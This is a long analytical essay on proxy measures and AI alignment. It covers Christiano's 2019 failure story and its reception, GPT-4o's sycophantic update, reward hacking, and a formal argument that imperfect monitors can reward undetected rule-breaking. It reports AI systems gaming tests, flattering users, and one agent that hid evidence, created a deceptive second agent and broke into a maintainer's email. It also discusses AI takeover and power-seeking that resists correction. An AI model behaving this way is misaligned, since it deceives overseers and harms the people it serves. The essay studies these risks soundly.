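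OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Wells Fargo took twelve years to follow its own investigators' advice about sales goals. OpenAI had a working earlier version to restore, and the flattery was crude enough for people to notice. Slightly subtler flattery might have lasted much longer, since the company's trial users had liked even this version.

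OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and try some models on volunteers first. Muller would probably approve of letting experienced judgment overrule a number. But the first promise is hard to keep when a tester has only a vague complaint, the figures are excellent and a competitor is about to release something. Facebook's researchers had stronger evidence than that and still couldn't get a change approved because of the engagement figures.

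### Reward hacking in coding and agent tasks

A model can't flatter an automatic test as it can a human rater, but it can pass one by writing code that recognizes the test cases, or by altering the tests. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. The problem predates chatbots. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent in a boat game that pursued reward signals at the expense of other measures of success.

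*The Cheating Machine* (Bordoloi, 2025) describes a finding by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that reward hacking can develop into sabotage and deceit. If so, developers can't dismiss a model's cheating on programming exercises as a minor problem confined to those exercises.

Agents also seem to pick up shortcuts from each other. Newsroom America, an automated news site, reported in November 2026 on Harvard-affiliated research in which 94% of AI coding agents broke the rules after seeing another agent's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only legitimate work. Those figures are secondhand, and an experiment that plants a bad example can't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Still, the difference is large, and it resembles what happened in New York's precincts and Wells Fargo's branches, where people learned from those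 around them what they could get away with. It also suggests a simple precaution, keeping successful shortcuts out of the work that other agents see.

Reward hacking could also affect businesses that use AI agents. *Anthropic Teaches 'Cheating' AI Models How To Behave*, an October 2026 article in the advertising trade publication MediaPost, warned that it could waste advertising money and corrupt consumer data.

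### Why penalties may not be enough

The obvious countermeasure is to watch for cheating and penalize it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes an agent that earns a reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule pays if

increase in the chance of success × reward > chance of detection × penalty

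Suppose success earns 10 points, and breaking a rule raises the chance of success from 40% to 90%. Breaking the rule then adds 5 points to the expected reward. If the monitor catches 30% of violations and the penalty is 12 points, the expected penalty is 3.6 points, so training favors the violation. Raising the penalty to 20 points makes the expected penalty 6, and training favors following the rule. But if the agent finds a method of breaking the rule that the monitor catches only 20% of the time, the expected penalty falls to 4 and training favors the violation again. More training gives the agent more chances to find such a method.

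Baum argues that an agent in this position can come to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want. Training can also favor motivated reasoning, even if nobody scores the reasoning. If an agent convinces itself that a rule doesn't apply, then breaks the rule and gets the reward, training strengthens whatever led to the reward, including that reasoning.

Separate training in good behavior might not fix this. If an agent can distinguish this training from its ordinary tasks, it can learn to follow the rules only during it. Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered patients, seems to have behaved when he thought he was under suspicion, but no one had trained him to do so.

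Baum's analysis shows what training can favor under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. With a good enough monitor, honesty is rewarded more than violations, and an agent may never find the violation that would have scored highest. The argument is strongest for long tasks that are hard to check, because the agent has many ways to succeed and the monitor misses more violations.

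Christiano is moderately optimistic about countermeasures in the short run. According to Patel's summary of the interview, fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). He made a similar prediction in 2019, when he wrote that people would successfully patch proxies for a while.

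### Christiano's warning in Toronto

In the opening of his first Hinton Lecture, given in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be about as helpless as one trying to stop the American military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

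According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, the argument behind the warning was that training rewards AI for getting a high score on a task rather than teaching it to help people, and that systems are learning to game the grading as they become more complex. Christiano and his host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, described RLHF as a temporary fix.

Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, an agent built on Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. A human maintainer stood in its way. The agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the malicious request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

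Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 that models were too weak for adversarial strategies, but this agent clearly wasn't. Like Austin's gremlins in the cockpit, it controlled what the person in charge could see. But the person it deceived was standing between it and its goal, and wasn't grading it. The incident is therefore good evidence that a model can deceive people to finish a task, but weaker evidence that models deceive their graders. One incident also can't show how often this happens.

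Christiano's odds are a judgment about how fast AI will improve and how people will respond, and no study of reward hacking could produce them. In the interview with Patel, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%. The takeover he described in Toronto resembles Part II of his 2019 essay more than Part I. By 2026 he seemed much more worried about AI systems seizing control than about society slowly drifting away from what people care about.

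### The mathematicians' complaint

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, objected that companies treat solving major problems with AI as the goal, when solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The medalists accept that AI can now solve such problems. Their objection is much closer to Part I. Tao (2026) published their declaration, which he had also signed, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It appeared a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in the field, according to Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*.

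The medalists say that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable proxy for new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing the solution, simplifying it and connecting it to other ideas, until a student could learn it from a textbook. AI companies often announce solutions in a rush, without isolating the new methods or citing the earlier work they relied on. The medalists fear that producing true-or-false answers faster and faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

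Solved problems can become a poor proxy for human understanding even when every proof is correct and no one has falsified data, as happens with doctored crime reports. The two went together because humans had to understand a problem to solve it, and that relationship may not hold once machines can solve problems. The best parallel is the Bank of England's trouble with M3, which remained an accurate count of deposits after it had stopped being a useful indicator of incomes.

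The goal can also advance when the proxy does not. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. He took the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences, and found that these second differences increased by a constant amount (7, 19, 37 and 61 give 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6). He then found a general rule for higher powers. He learned a lot, although he had achieved nothing by the standard of problems solved.

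More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by September 16. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two more skeptical replies. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for publishing papers. He finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for being good at producing it. He also sees no reason to have expected large companies to share mathematicians' aims.

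Doğan is right that the problem didn't start with AI, since Kerr made nearly the same complaint about universities in 1975, but that doesn't make the medalists wrong. When each paper takes somebody months of thought, the author learns something along the way, which limits the damage from a badly chosen reward. The damage could be much greater once a paper takes an afternoon and nobody learns anything from it.

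Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, disputes the goal itself. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and some proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. He thinks people can study what the machines produce and decide what is worth understanding. His hope is reasonable, even though his employer has an interest in the matter, but it depends on whether enough people will still do this slow work once someone else has taken credit for the result.

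In *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (Jeong, 2026), a report for a South Korean news site, the social scientist Park Han-woo connects the declaration to an older campaign against metrics. He reads a 2015 statement from Leiden on research evaluation as a warning not to let numbers replace scholarship, and he reads the medalists as adding that speed and the mass production of right answers must not replace understanding. The declaration also claims, more broadly, that the same thing could happen in other creative professions and eventually to "all of humanity."

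### From one model to a whole society

In most of the older cases, somebody decided to cheat. GPT-4o flattered people because flattering answers scored well, so training made them more likely. Nobody at OpenAI chose this, and the model didn't need a motive. That left no culprit to dismiss or report, but also nobody to defend the practice. OpenAI could replace the model in a day, whereas Wells Fargo still had the problem after dismissing thousands of employees.

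A failure in one model can also affect far more people at once than a failure in one precinct. Around the time of the update, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many had begun asking it for deeply personal advice. Whenever a chatbot just tells users what they want to hear, it fails at one of Christiano's hard-to-measure goals, helping people find out what is true.

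That still falls short of the 2019 story, which needs many such systems in companies, police forces and governments, each pursuing its own target, with nobody able to correct them. OpenAI's testers could tell that something was wrong, and the company could fix the system from outside. Mathematicians can still tell understanding from a list of solved problems, and 25 of the most eminent said so publicly within days of a major result. But they can't make the companies stop, and a company that stopped would leave the famous problems to its rivals. This is the competitive pressure that Christiano described in his reply to Hanson about the young monarch.

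The checks may weaken because human judgment is expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced their human judges with a model for that reason. In its account of how it trains ChatGPT, OpenAI mentions sample answers written by "humans or existing models." Each substitution can make sense on its own, and a model may judge more consistently than people do. But if the next flattering model is trained on the last one's answers, and a third model grades them both, the people who said the model felt slightly off will have less and less influence on the result.

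## How alignment researchers received the story

Alignment researchers noticed almost immediately that Christiano's story resembled problems people already had. It is less clear whether the resemblance made them take the story less seriously. The main evidence is the 55 comments and reviews on *What failure looks like*, a few essays that responded to it, and a 2021 survey. If the resemblance did have this effect, some readers should have dismissed the story as just another example of Goodhart's law, and researchers who compared it with other AI dangers should have ranked it near the bottom.

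### Readers who recognized the problem

In 2019 Zvi Mowshowitz, a prolific writer on the forum, asked whether the essay was about a future catastrophe or was "just a description of current events." He thought that long before machine learning, people had been bad at pursuing anything they couldn't measure quickly, and that machine learning was already making this much worse. He complained that even on LessWrong it was nearly impossible to persuade people with a concern that nobody could measure.

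Mowshowitz still engaged with the story, asking what someone should do if they believe the collapse has already started. Mowshowitz's comment became the third-highest-scoring one on the post, so a fair number of readers probably shared the worry, or at least wanted an answer. John Maxwell, another commenter, suggested getting a job at a company that controls an important algorithm.

Tobias Baumann, who studies risks of large-scale future suffering, drew a more skeptical conclusion from the same resemblance. He pointed out that people in organizations already optimize for what is easy to measure, and that companies already seek influence, usually within limits that others can enforce. He called these "perennial issues" that AI might make better or worse, and asked why anyone should expect worse. He thought the preference for measurable goals was a limitation of current machine learning, and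 that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue other goals too.

Christiano replied that machine learning mostly means a few technologies that "try a bunch of things and do more of what works." He agreed that AI in general doesn't have to favor measurable goals. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong, and added that overcoming the problem would in some sense require solving alignment.

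This answer is reasonable, but it concedes a lot by making the story depend on how people happen to build AI. Baumann could then be right about intelligence in general, and Christiano about the systems companies actually train. Language models have since provided evidence for both sides. They can follow a vague request that nobody has turned into a number, as Baumann expected, but developers still train them on ratings and test results.

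Donald Hobson was more reassured than Baumann. He imagined AI systems somewhat better than those of 2019 that learn by trial and error. One controls a city's traffic lights and makes people drive in circles, because moving cars don't count as a traffic jam. Another lowers reported crime by making the report form longer, and people quickly see what it is doing. Such a system would have to fail and be patched many times before it found a trick that nobody noticed, and the public failures would make people slower to trust the next one. Hobson didn't expect these systems to be much more powerful, or any worse aligned, than modern capitalism. (He did think that a far more capable system could arrive at any time and make the whole discussion irrelevant.)

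Hobson found the comparison with capitalism comforting. A few years later, the commenter ericfitz described Christiano's sentence about corporations as the most succinct summary of the problems with "corporatism" they had seen. People evidently disagree about how well capitalism is working, and this affects how worrying they find its resemblance to the AI story.

The clearest complaint about novelty came from a reader called niplav, who reviewed Christiano's post in the winter of 2020–21. niplav pointed out that people already follow measured incentives and produce results they didn't intend, and added that "Goodhart's law is a thing." niplav couldn't tell whether Christiano's parenthesis about nothing being novel referred to his own earlier thoughts, ideas that circulated among his friends, or existing texts, and wanted a link to Goodhart's law "or an explanation why it is something different."

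niplav, the reader who most wanted Christiano to acknowledge the older idea, complained about missing citations but otherwise liked the essay, and had often used it to explain what attention-grabbing apps do to people. niplav was more skeptical of Part II than of Part I, the more familiar half.

### Ratings, reviews and a survey

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, promoted Christiano's essay to the site's curated list in 2019 and said he expected it to be a reference work for quite a while. In the site's later review of that year's writing, 88 people voted on 116 posts. The 61 voters with at least 1,000 points from other users ranked the essay first.

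Wei Dai, in an early comment that scored highest, worried that the story's vivid account of one risk would stick in readers' minds until they thought it was the main or only thing to worry about. He listed several AI dangers that the story left out, such as AI-powered persuasion that makes everyone effectively insane.

The votes and most of the praise cover both halves of the essay, so they are weaker evidence about Part I. Rohin Shah, nominating it for the review, singled out Part II as a good description of the kind of scenario he was trying to prevent. Zack Davis valued the essay for showing how AI risk could play out in a society that AI had already changed. He described Part I as a dark mirror of an optimistic essay Christiano wrote in 2013, in which the economy also takes off but human values mostly survive.

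In their 2021 survey, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett treated the two halves of the story as separate scenarios. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Respondents then divided the probability among "other" and five scenarios: a sudden superintelligence, Part I, Part II, a war that AI helps to cause, and deliberate misuse.

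The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. A later summary of the results gives an average of 18% for Part I and 16% each for Part II and the sudden superintelligence scenario. That two-point difference means very little because the 75 respondents disagreed so much. For every scenario, at least one person gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their own answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

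These results are evidence against the idea that researchers generally dismissed Part I as old news. If most of them had, the median would have been close to zero. But the survey is a crude measure of this, mainly because nobody asked whether the scenarios were new. A researcher could find Part I familiar and still give it 40%.

The conditional wording also makes the answers easy to misread, because a higher answer doesn't necessarily mean the respondent considers Part I more likely. A skeptic who thinks AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and assigns half of that to Part I would answer 50%. A pessimist who thinks the chance is 50% and assigns a tenth of it to Part I would answer only 10%, despite considering Part I five times as likely as the skeptic does (5% against 1%).

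The survey had other problems. The scenarios overlap, since Part I can turn into Part II, but respondents had to split their probability among them. The definition of a catastrophe technically included cases of too little AI, such as a nuclear war that a well-aligned system could have prevented, and the surveyors later agreed that they should have made this clearer. They also wrote only to people already working on AI safety or governance, which excluded anyone who had found the subject stale and moved on to other work.

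The story's resemblance to older critiques of metrics may have helped it spread, since a reader who has heard of fudged crime statistics can follow it in a few sentences. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a 2021 blog post about the survey, labeled Part I "Goodharting ourselves to death" and explained it with votes, profits and reported crimes. According to the post, such proxies work "sort of okay" in normal human society, but it is much easier to train AI to raise the number than to satisfy the value behind it.

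One commenter on a later overview of AI threats discounted the story's popularity. The commenter thought people would tend to find Part I more plausible than a sudden takeover because it looks more normal, whether or not it was more plausible. This is speculation about other people's psychology, but it fits niplav's preference for Part I and is the opposite of what one would expect if familiarity had put people off.

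### Why some researchers doubted it

Most doubts about Part I concern what would happen next. Shah wrote in 2019 that he somewhat expected even Part I "to be solved by default." He thought the story assumes human reasoning stays as powerful as it is now, when people could use increasingly capable AI systems to improve it. A city that can't understand its automated police department could ask another AI system to explain what the department is doing.

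Christiano's view was similar. He wrote in the same comments that his median outcome was people solving intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, although he had become much gloomier by 2026. But somebody has to train Shah's explaining system too, and it could learn to give explanations that merely satisfy people, much as GPT-4o learned to flatter. Shah may still be right that this is easier than it sounds, because people can check an explanation against other evidence more easily than they can discover the problem on their own.

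Carl Shulman doubted that the world could stay in the condition Part I describes, and expected it to move to one extreme or the other. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo most of the manipulation that comes from maximizing clicks, while people who had lost the power to undo such manipulation would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

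A commenter called SoerenMind questioned the hopeful half of this argument, saying that a somewhat aligned system may pursue the wrong thing when people ask it to solve alignment, just as it does on other tasks. The commenter added that the plan works best if people can check the system's solutions, but if they can, supervising AI was never so hard.

Christiano accepted much of what Shulman said about timing, which changes how the story compares with older institutional failures. He thought AI systems might take over by force perhaps a year or so after the stage that Part I describes. He had focused on that stage because it contained the last moments when people could have done something, and he admitted that in this sense "Part I is misleading." He considered its last sentence, about humanity spreading through the stars, the most misleading part.

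Readers who imagined a very long version of CompStat had a different story in mind from Christiano's. His essay makes that mistake easy, because a gradual loss of purpose under bad measures sounds like the decades-long decline of an institution. Shulman complained that the wording misled readers into thinking that no robot armies were involved, and gave a Vox article as an example. Christiano thought Vox had done better with Part I than with Part II.

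A LessWrong user called Grue_Slinky offered a historical case in which people simply corrected a bad proxy. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for finding the best value of a weighted sum within fixed limits. He used it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

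The method goes to extremes because a weighted sum gives every unit of a food the same value, so the 500th gallon of vinegar counts for as much as the first unless somebody adds a limit. Grue_Slinky argued that people try a new technique on everything, quickly notice where it doesn't work, and stop using it there. People mostly used computers for problems they wanted to solve, though somebody in 1950 could have worried that computers would make everyone forget love, honor and justice because nobody could calculate them.

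Dantzig had advantages that the people in Part I lack: he was going to eat the diet himself, he could see that the answer was absurd, and he had no rival who was gaining on him by following it. A better comparison for Part I would be a diet that looks sensible but makes people ill after twenty years. Many of the older institutional cases are less reassuring than Dantzig's. The English eye clinic met its target while patients went blind, and managers had no reason to suspect this from the figures.

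Grue_Slinky also saw no sign of the story coming true by the end of the 2010s, even though companies were already using a lot of machine learning. One person replied that the story applies only once AI runs a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, and that this has almost no historical precedent. The reply explains the missing evidence, but it also implies that nobody can expect much warning.

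Grue_Slinky's remaining objection is more interesting: the story singles out what is easy to measure, but machine learning also favors problems with a lot of data. A country's GDP is easy to look up, but even a long record contains at most a few hundred figures, far too few for deep learning. AI might therefore improve the study of individual markets much faster than the study of whole economies. This seems right, and it limits how many measurable goals AI will quickly get better at pursuing. But there is some reason to worry more about measurement, because a shortage of data mostly makes AI less useful, while a bad measure can make a very capable system do harm.

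### Ngo's critique and what he withdrew

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, wrote a longer critique about two years after the essay appeared. He read Part I as describing narrow AI systems, without goals of their own, that competition would force companies and governments to adopt. He didn't find this convincing, arguing that new technologies usually do more good than harm, that people usually restrict the harmful uses, and that a looming catastrophe should produce unusually strong support for restrictions.

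Ngo also doubted that institutions were under nearly enough pressure to hand over control. Most of them seemed to him almost immune to optimization, not over-optimized. He would have welcomed any scrutiny of laws by voters, and the biggest technology companies had hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve. He couldn't see how anyone would train a narrow system to commit extortion successfully, when the arrest might come months later. He thought a system that could plan that far ahead should also be able to learn vaguer and better goals.

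Christiano answered that he had never meant to limit the story to narrow systems. The AI systems in Part I may understand the world in great detail. People do the trial and error, because when they don't understand what a system is doing, they have to choose among systems by their results. He also expected measurable goals to become easier to pursue than other goals, so that whoever pursued them would control a growing share of resources, but he wasn't predicting fiercer competition.

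Ngo then added a note to his essay saying he no longer fully endorsed that part, and by the end of the exchange he was much more sympathetic to the argument. His early reading was an easy mistake to make, because someone who thinks of Part I as a target set for police, but with more computing power, will naturally picture a rather stupid system that optimizes one number. The resemblance to older problems may have encouraged his reading, though Ngo didn't say so.

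Alignment researchers continued to disagree about how well people could check the results. Ngo distinguished the easily collected feedback that developers use to train a system from the evidence that people can gather, with much more effort, once it is in use. He argued that whole academic fields could spend years studying the effects of an important AI system. The system wouldn't have learned to game those studies, because developers wouldn't have trained it on them.

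Chicago's schools give Ngo some support, because teachers who had learned to raise scores on the high-stakes test did not do the same for the Illinois test. But Christiano expected the gap between the two kinds of evidence to be smaller for AI, because developers would also want systems that do well on the expensive evaluations. He thought developers could quite realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans for training.

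A system might also learn a more general lesson from its training, such as to do whatever people will rate highly. It could then seek high ratings from new evaluators after training, as if the Chicago teachers had learned how to raise scores on any test. Ngo thought a system would more naturally learn to follow instructions, while Christiano considered both outcomes possible. Only experiments with AI systems could settle this question, and records from schools and hospitals are of little use.

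### Clarke on why the world would get stuck

Ngo's original complaint was partly that such a large claim rested on half a blog post and one follow-up. The follow-up was by Clarke, who spent about 70 hours on it in 2020 and talked to around ten people. Clarke thought Christiano had left it unclear why the world would get stuck and how bad it would be if it did. To fill in the missing explanation, Clarke described five mechanisms and looked for precedents:

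| Mechanism | Why people can't easily turn back | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Anyone who gives up the AI systems alone falls behind | Power companies that keep burning fossil fuels |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the systems oppose restrictions | Oil companies that lobby against European climate laws |
| Genuine ambiguity | The figures look good, so people disagree about whether anything is wrong | Māori tribes that gained from early trade with the British |
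| Dependency and lost skills | Society needs the systems, and people forget how to do the work | Farming communities that could no longer live by hunting and gathering |
| Opposition | AI systems mislead people or resist changes that would lower their scores | British confiscation of Māori land |

Clarke considered the colonization of New Zealand a fairly close analogy for the story. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Each tribe had good reason to sell land for guns and metal tools, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. But the sales let more settlers come. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers, and in 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for the equivalent of about 225,000 New Zealand dollars today. Once the British were well established, they broke land agreements, confiscated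 more land and fought wars. By 1872 they had a great deal of influence over the country's future.

This matched how Shah would expect such a failure to happen. He considered dependency and opposition the most important reasons why people couldn't turn back. He was less convinced by some of Clarke's modern examples. Clarke had cited biased crime-prediction software as a case of police departments sacrificing fairness to pursue easy goals. Shah replied that people might still prefer the software, on reflection, to more crime, higher costs and human bias. Clarke accepted the point but added that choosing the software now could make it harder to remove later, when more capable systems could do more damage.

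Hardly any of these precedents depends on a misleading performance measure. No badly chosen indicator caused the Māori to lose their land, and early farmers weren't maximizing a harvest statistic. The cases that look most like the beginning of Christiano's story, such as police figures and hospital targets, remained reversible. Clarke had to look outside the literature on metrics to find changes that people couldn't reverse. This is a good reason to think the older critics were describing only part of the problem.

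Clarke was also unsure how bad the final outcome would be, and described four possibilities. Humans might slowly die out, as insects do when people take over their habitat. They might live long and healthy lives in addictive but unrewarding virtual worlds. They might be better off than today while controlling only about 1% of what humanity could have had. Or they might keep correcting the proxies and end up with much of what they value. Clarke believed Christiano had the 1% version in mind, but couldn't see why it was the most likely.

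Other readers were just as divided, and people who agreed that Part I was plausible could have quite different ideas of what it described. The person who told Grue_Slinky about the 90% threshold usually imagined people leading great lives with little say over the future. This person had mentioned the idea to about six people interested in AI safety, and none of them shared the impression. They found Part I convincing as a world worse to live in than the present one.

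### Christiano on power-seeking

A reader called Mau later argued that Clarke's mechanisms couldn't make the problem permanent unless AI systems sought power. Lobbying, disagreement and dependence on technology all slow people down, but there is no obvious reason for them to become much worse over hundreds of years. YouTube, for example, first used a recommender that maximized clicks and later changed it to learn from human feedback. Mau thought that only AI systems opposing such repairs would reliably stop them, and counted that opposition as power-seeking.

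Christiano largely agreed. In a comment that Mau quoted in the discussion under *What failure looks like*, he treated "catastrophic versions" of getting what you measure as a form of misaligned power-seeking, which he called "the main way the problem is locked in." He thought that proxy failures without power-seeking might still make it harder to use AI for tasks such as improving government. But he compared that loss to the failings of the education system and didn't consider it an existential threat in itself.

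Kerr, Muller, and Bevan and Hood wrote about failures in which nobody takes control of the institution. By Christiano's later account, people would probably survive that part of the problem. A researcher who cares mainly about extinction would then have a good reason to work on power-seeking AI instead, whether or not the rest of the story seemed new.

### Three meanings of "not new"

People who say a problem isn't new may mean that they already know about it, that someone else is dealing with it, or that people have lived with it before and can do so again. A researcher who already knows about a problem may still want to work on it, but one who thinks another profession is handling it probably won't.

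Researchers already knew about the problem. Christiano said so in the essay, as did niplav and Mowshowitz in their comments. But knowing about it rarely seems to have lowered anyone's opinion of the story.

There is almost no sign that anyone thought others were already handling the problem, and no commenter wrote that economists, management scholars or police reformers were doing so. Ngo came closest by pointing out that governments already regulate banks, hospitals and schools heavily to prevent much smaller harms. Shah was optimistic about what people would do with future AI systems, so his view isn't really an example of this.

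Many of the serious doubts rested on the belief that the outcome wouldn't be catastrophic. Baumann thought things might get better or worse, Hobson expected something like capitalism, Grue_Slinky expected people to notice and stop, and Hanson expected ordinary losses from delegation. The story's resemblance to the failures of metric-driven institutions counted against it here, because people have survived every familiar case.

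That inference is weak if the damage depends on how hard somebody optimizes, as it did in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, because surviving many mild cases is then little evidence about surviving an extreme one. The critics needed another reason to think that AI would stay within the familiar range. Hobson argued that trial and error makes failures public, and Grue_Slinky relied on much the same argument.

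Kovarik (2024) distinguishes the familiar version of Goodhart's law from "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" and takes no position on whether the extreme version is true. The paper identifies conditions that a model would have to meet to be useful for evaluating specific arguments for the extreme version. Each condition makes the model much more complicated, so a formal test might be exceedingly difficult. Kovarik concludes that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the dynamics behind the risk, whether or not the risk is real. This explains why the commenters could agree about Goodhart's law and still disagree about the future.

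This evidence reveals little about readers who wrote nothing. Someone who found the essay stale would probably have closed the page without commenting, and someone who considered bad metrics a subject for management scholars had little reason to say so on an AI forum. The lack of comments about other professions is therefore only weak evidence that nobody thought this way. Votes don't show why people cast them, and the survey left out people who had never entered the field. The revival of interest in slow AI failures in 2025 is also inconclusive, because AI had changed so much by then.

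An experiment could help show whether the story's resemblance to older critiques of institutions hurt its reception. Researchers who haven't read the essay could read a version, chosen at random, with or without a page on police figures and hospital targets. They would then rate how new and how likely the problem is, and say whether they would spend a year on it. If the extra page lowered only the ratings for novelty, the resemblance probably did the story little harm. If it also made researchers less willing to work on the problem, the comments on LessWrong make the story's reception look better than it was.

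## Attempts to use the older work in AI safety

Most people who noticed that Christiano's story resembled older problems only mentioned Goodhart's law or corporate lobbying. A few researchers asked what economists, lawyers and management scholars had learned about working with bad measures, and whether AI developers could use it. One of these attempts came out in April 2018, eleven months before Christiano's essay.

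### Contracts that leave things out

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the law professor Gillian Hadfield compared the reward that trains an AI system to a contract. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation, and nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but it doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas. They think rewards have gaps for much the same reasons:

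| Why contracts have gaps | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every situation | Designers overlook harmful side effects |
| Drafting every clause costs too much | Building a fuller reward costs too much |
| A court couldn't verify something | No known technique can train the system on it |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | Designers expect to revise the reward |

They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable," and that designers should therefore work out how to get acceptable behavior from a reward they know to be incomplete.

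Courts and customs fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. Suppose a robot earns its reward by moving boxes across a room, and a vase is later put in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also doesn't mention vases walks around it, expecting to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed if it breaks. Everyone involved treats the contract as though it contained a clause about breakages.

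Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to predict whether a community would judge a particular action wrongful, and to count such a judgment against the action. They compare this to Adam Smith's "impartial spectator," the imagined observer through whose eyes people judge their own conduct. They don't recommend programming a community's norms into the robot, because norms depend too much on the situation. The vase might be sacred, or the boxes might hold equipment that trauma patients need within minutes.

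This would help with Part I if it worked. An automated police department with a target for complaints would not need a separate rule against frightening victims. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that external penalties, such as fines and lost business, "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context." The internal spectator remains, but its predictions are another proxy. A system would have to learn them from cases that people saw and judged, so it might learn to avoid only the wrongdoing that people can see.

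Predicting what people would object to has become much easier for AI systems since 2018. Any current chatbot can explain why a worker shouldn't knock over a vase. The Claude-based agent that posted malicious code and hid the evidence could presumably have predicted that people would object. It is harder to get a system to give that prediction more weight than completing its task.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also borrowed an idea about ownership. When a contract can't cover the important decisions, it sometimes makes sense to sell the business to the agent, who then bears the consequences of those decisions. The AI equivalent is to base the reward on wider results. For a system that labels photographs for a social network, the reward might depend on advertising revenue and bad publicity as well as correct labels. When Google's software labeled Black people as gorillas, it probably harmed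 the company on all these measures.

A wider reward of this kind would catch mistakes that hurt the company but not those that help it and hurt everybody else. This matters because corporate profit is one of the proxies that go wrong in the 2019 story.

Later alignment work, including *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), cites the paper. Hadfield also returned to contracts in her work with Koh on AI agents.

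### Better measures and gentler optimization

David Manheim's work on metrics began with organizations. In an essay for the blog Ribbonfarm, *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals* (2016), he argued that metrics can't make up for goals that nobody has properly specified. As an example, he wrote that he had no particular goal on Twitter, so his behavior drifted toward what the site measured.

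Manheim's later paper on less-flawed metrics separates two jobs: choosing a measure closer to the goal and stopping people from exploiting whatever gap remains. To choose a measure, Manheim would have designers decide whom it will affect and which goals it serves before they list candidates, then compare the candidates on cost, speed, simplicity, transparency, fairness and how easily somebody could corrupt them. These qualities conflict. For example, a survey of crime victims costs more and takes longer than a daily count of police reports, but officers control the reports and would find the survey much harder to influence.

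AI developers could use the same checklist before choosing a training signal. The thumbs-up ratings behind the flattering GPT-4o update were cheap, immediate and simple, but they would have done badly on corruptibility because a model can earn them by pleasing people.

The checklist requires someone who can state the goal, or at least recognize it, which is the difficulty Manheim described in 2016. This is feasible when the goal is fewer burglaries. If the goal is to help people live good lives, though, the checklist might show that every candidate measure is poor without producing a better one.

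Thomas and Uminsky wrote about AI directly. They point out that deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most current AI, is by definition a process in which a measure is the target. One of their examples is a model that seemed to predict strokes from medical records. Some of its best predictors, such as accidental injuries and colonoscopies, made no medical sense. The records showed who had received a stroke diagnosis, not who had suffered a stroke, so the model was largely identifying people who used a lot of health care.

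Thomas and Uminsky's first remedy is to use several measures at once. The law firm Clifford Chance stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work. The Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank measured performance over three time horizons. Thomas and Uminsky advise against combining such measures into a single score.

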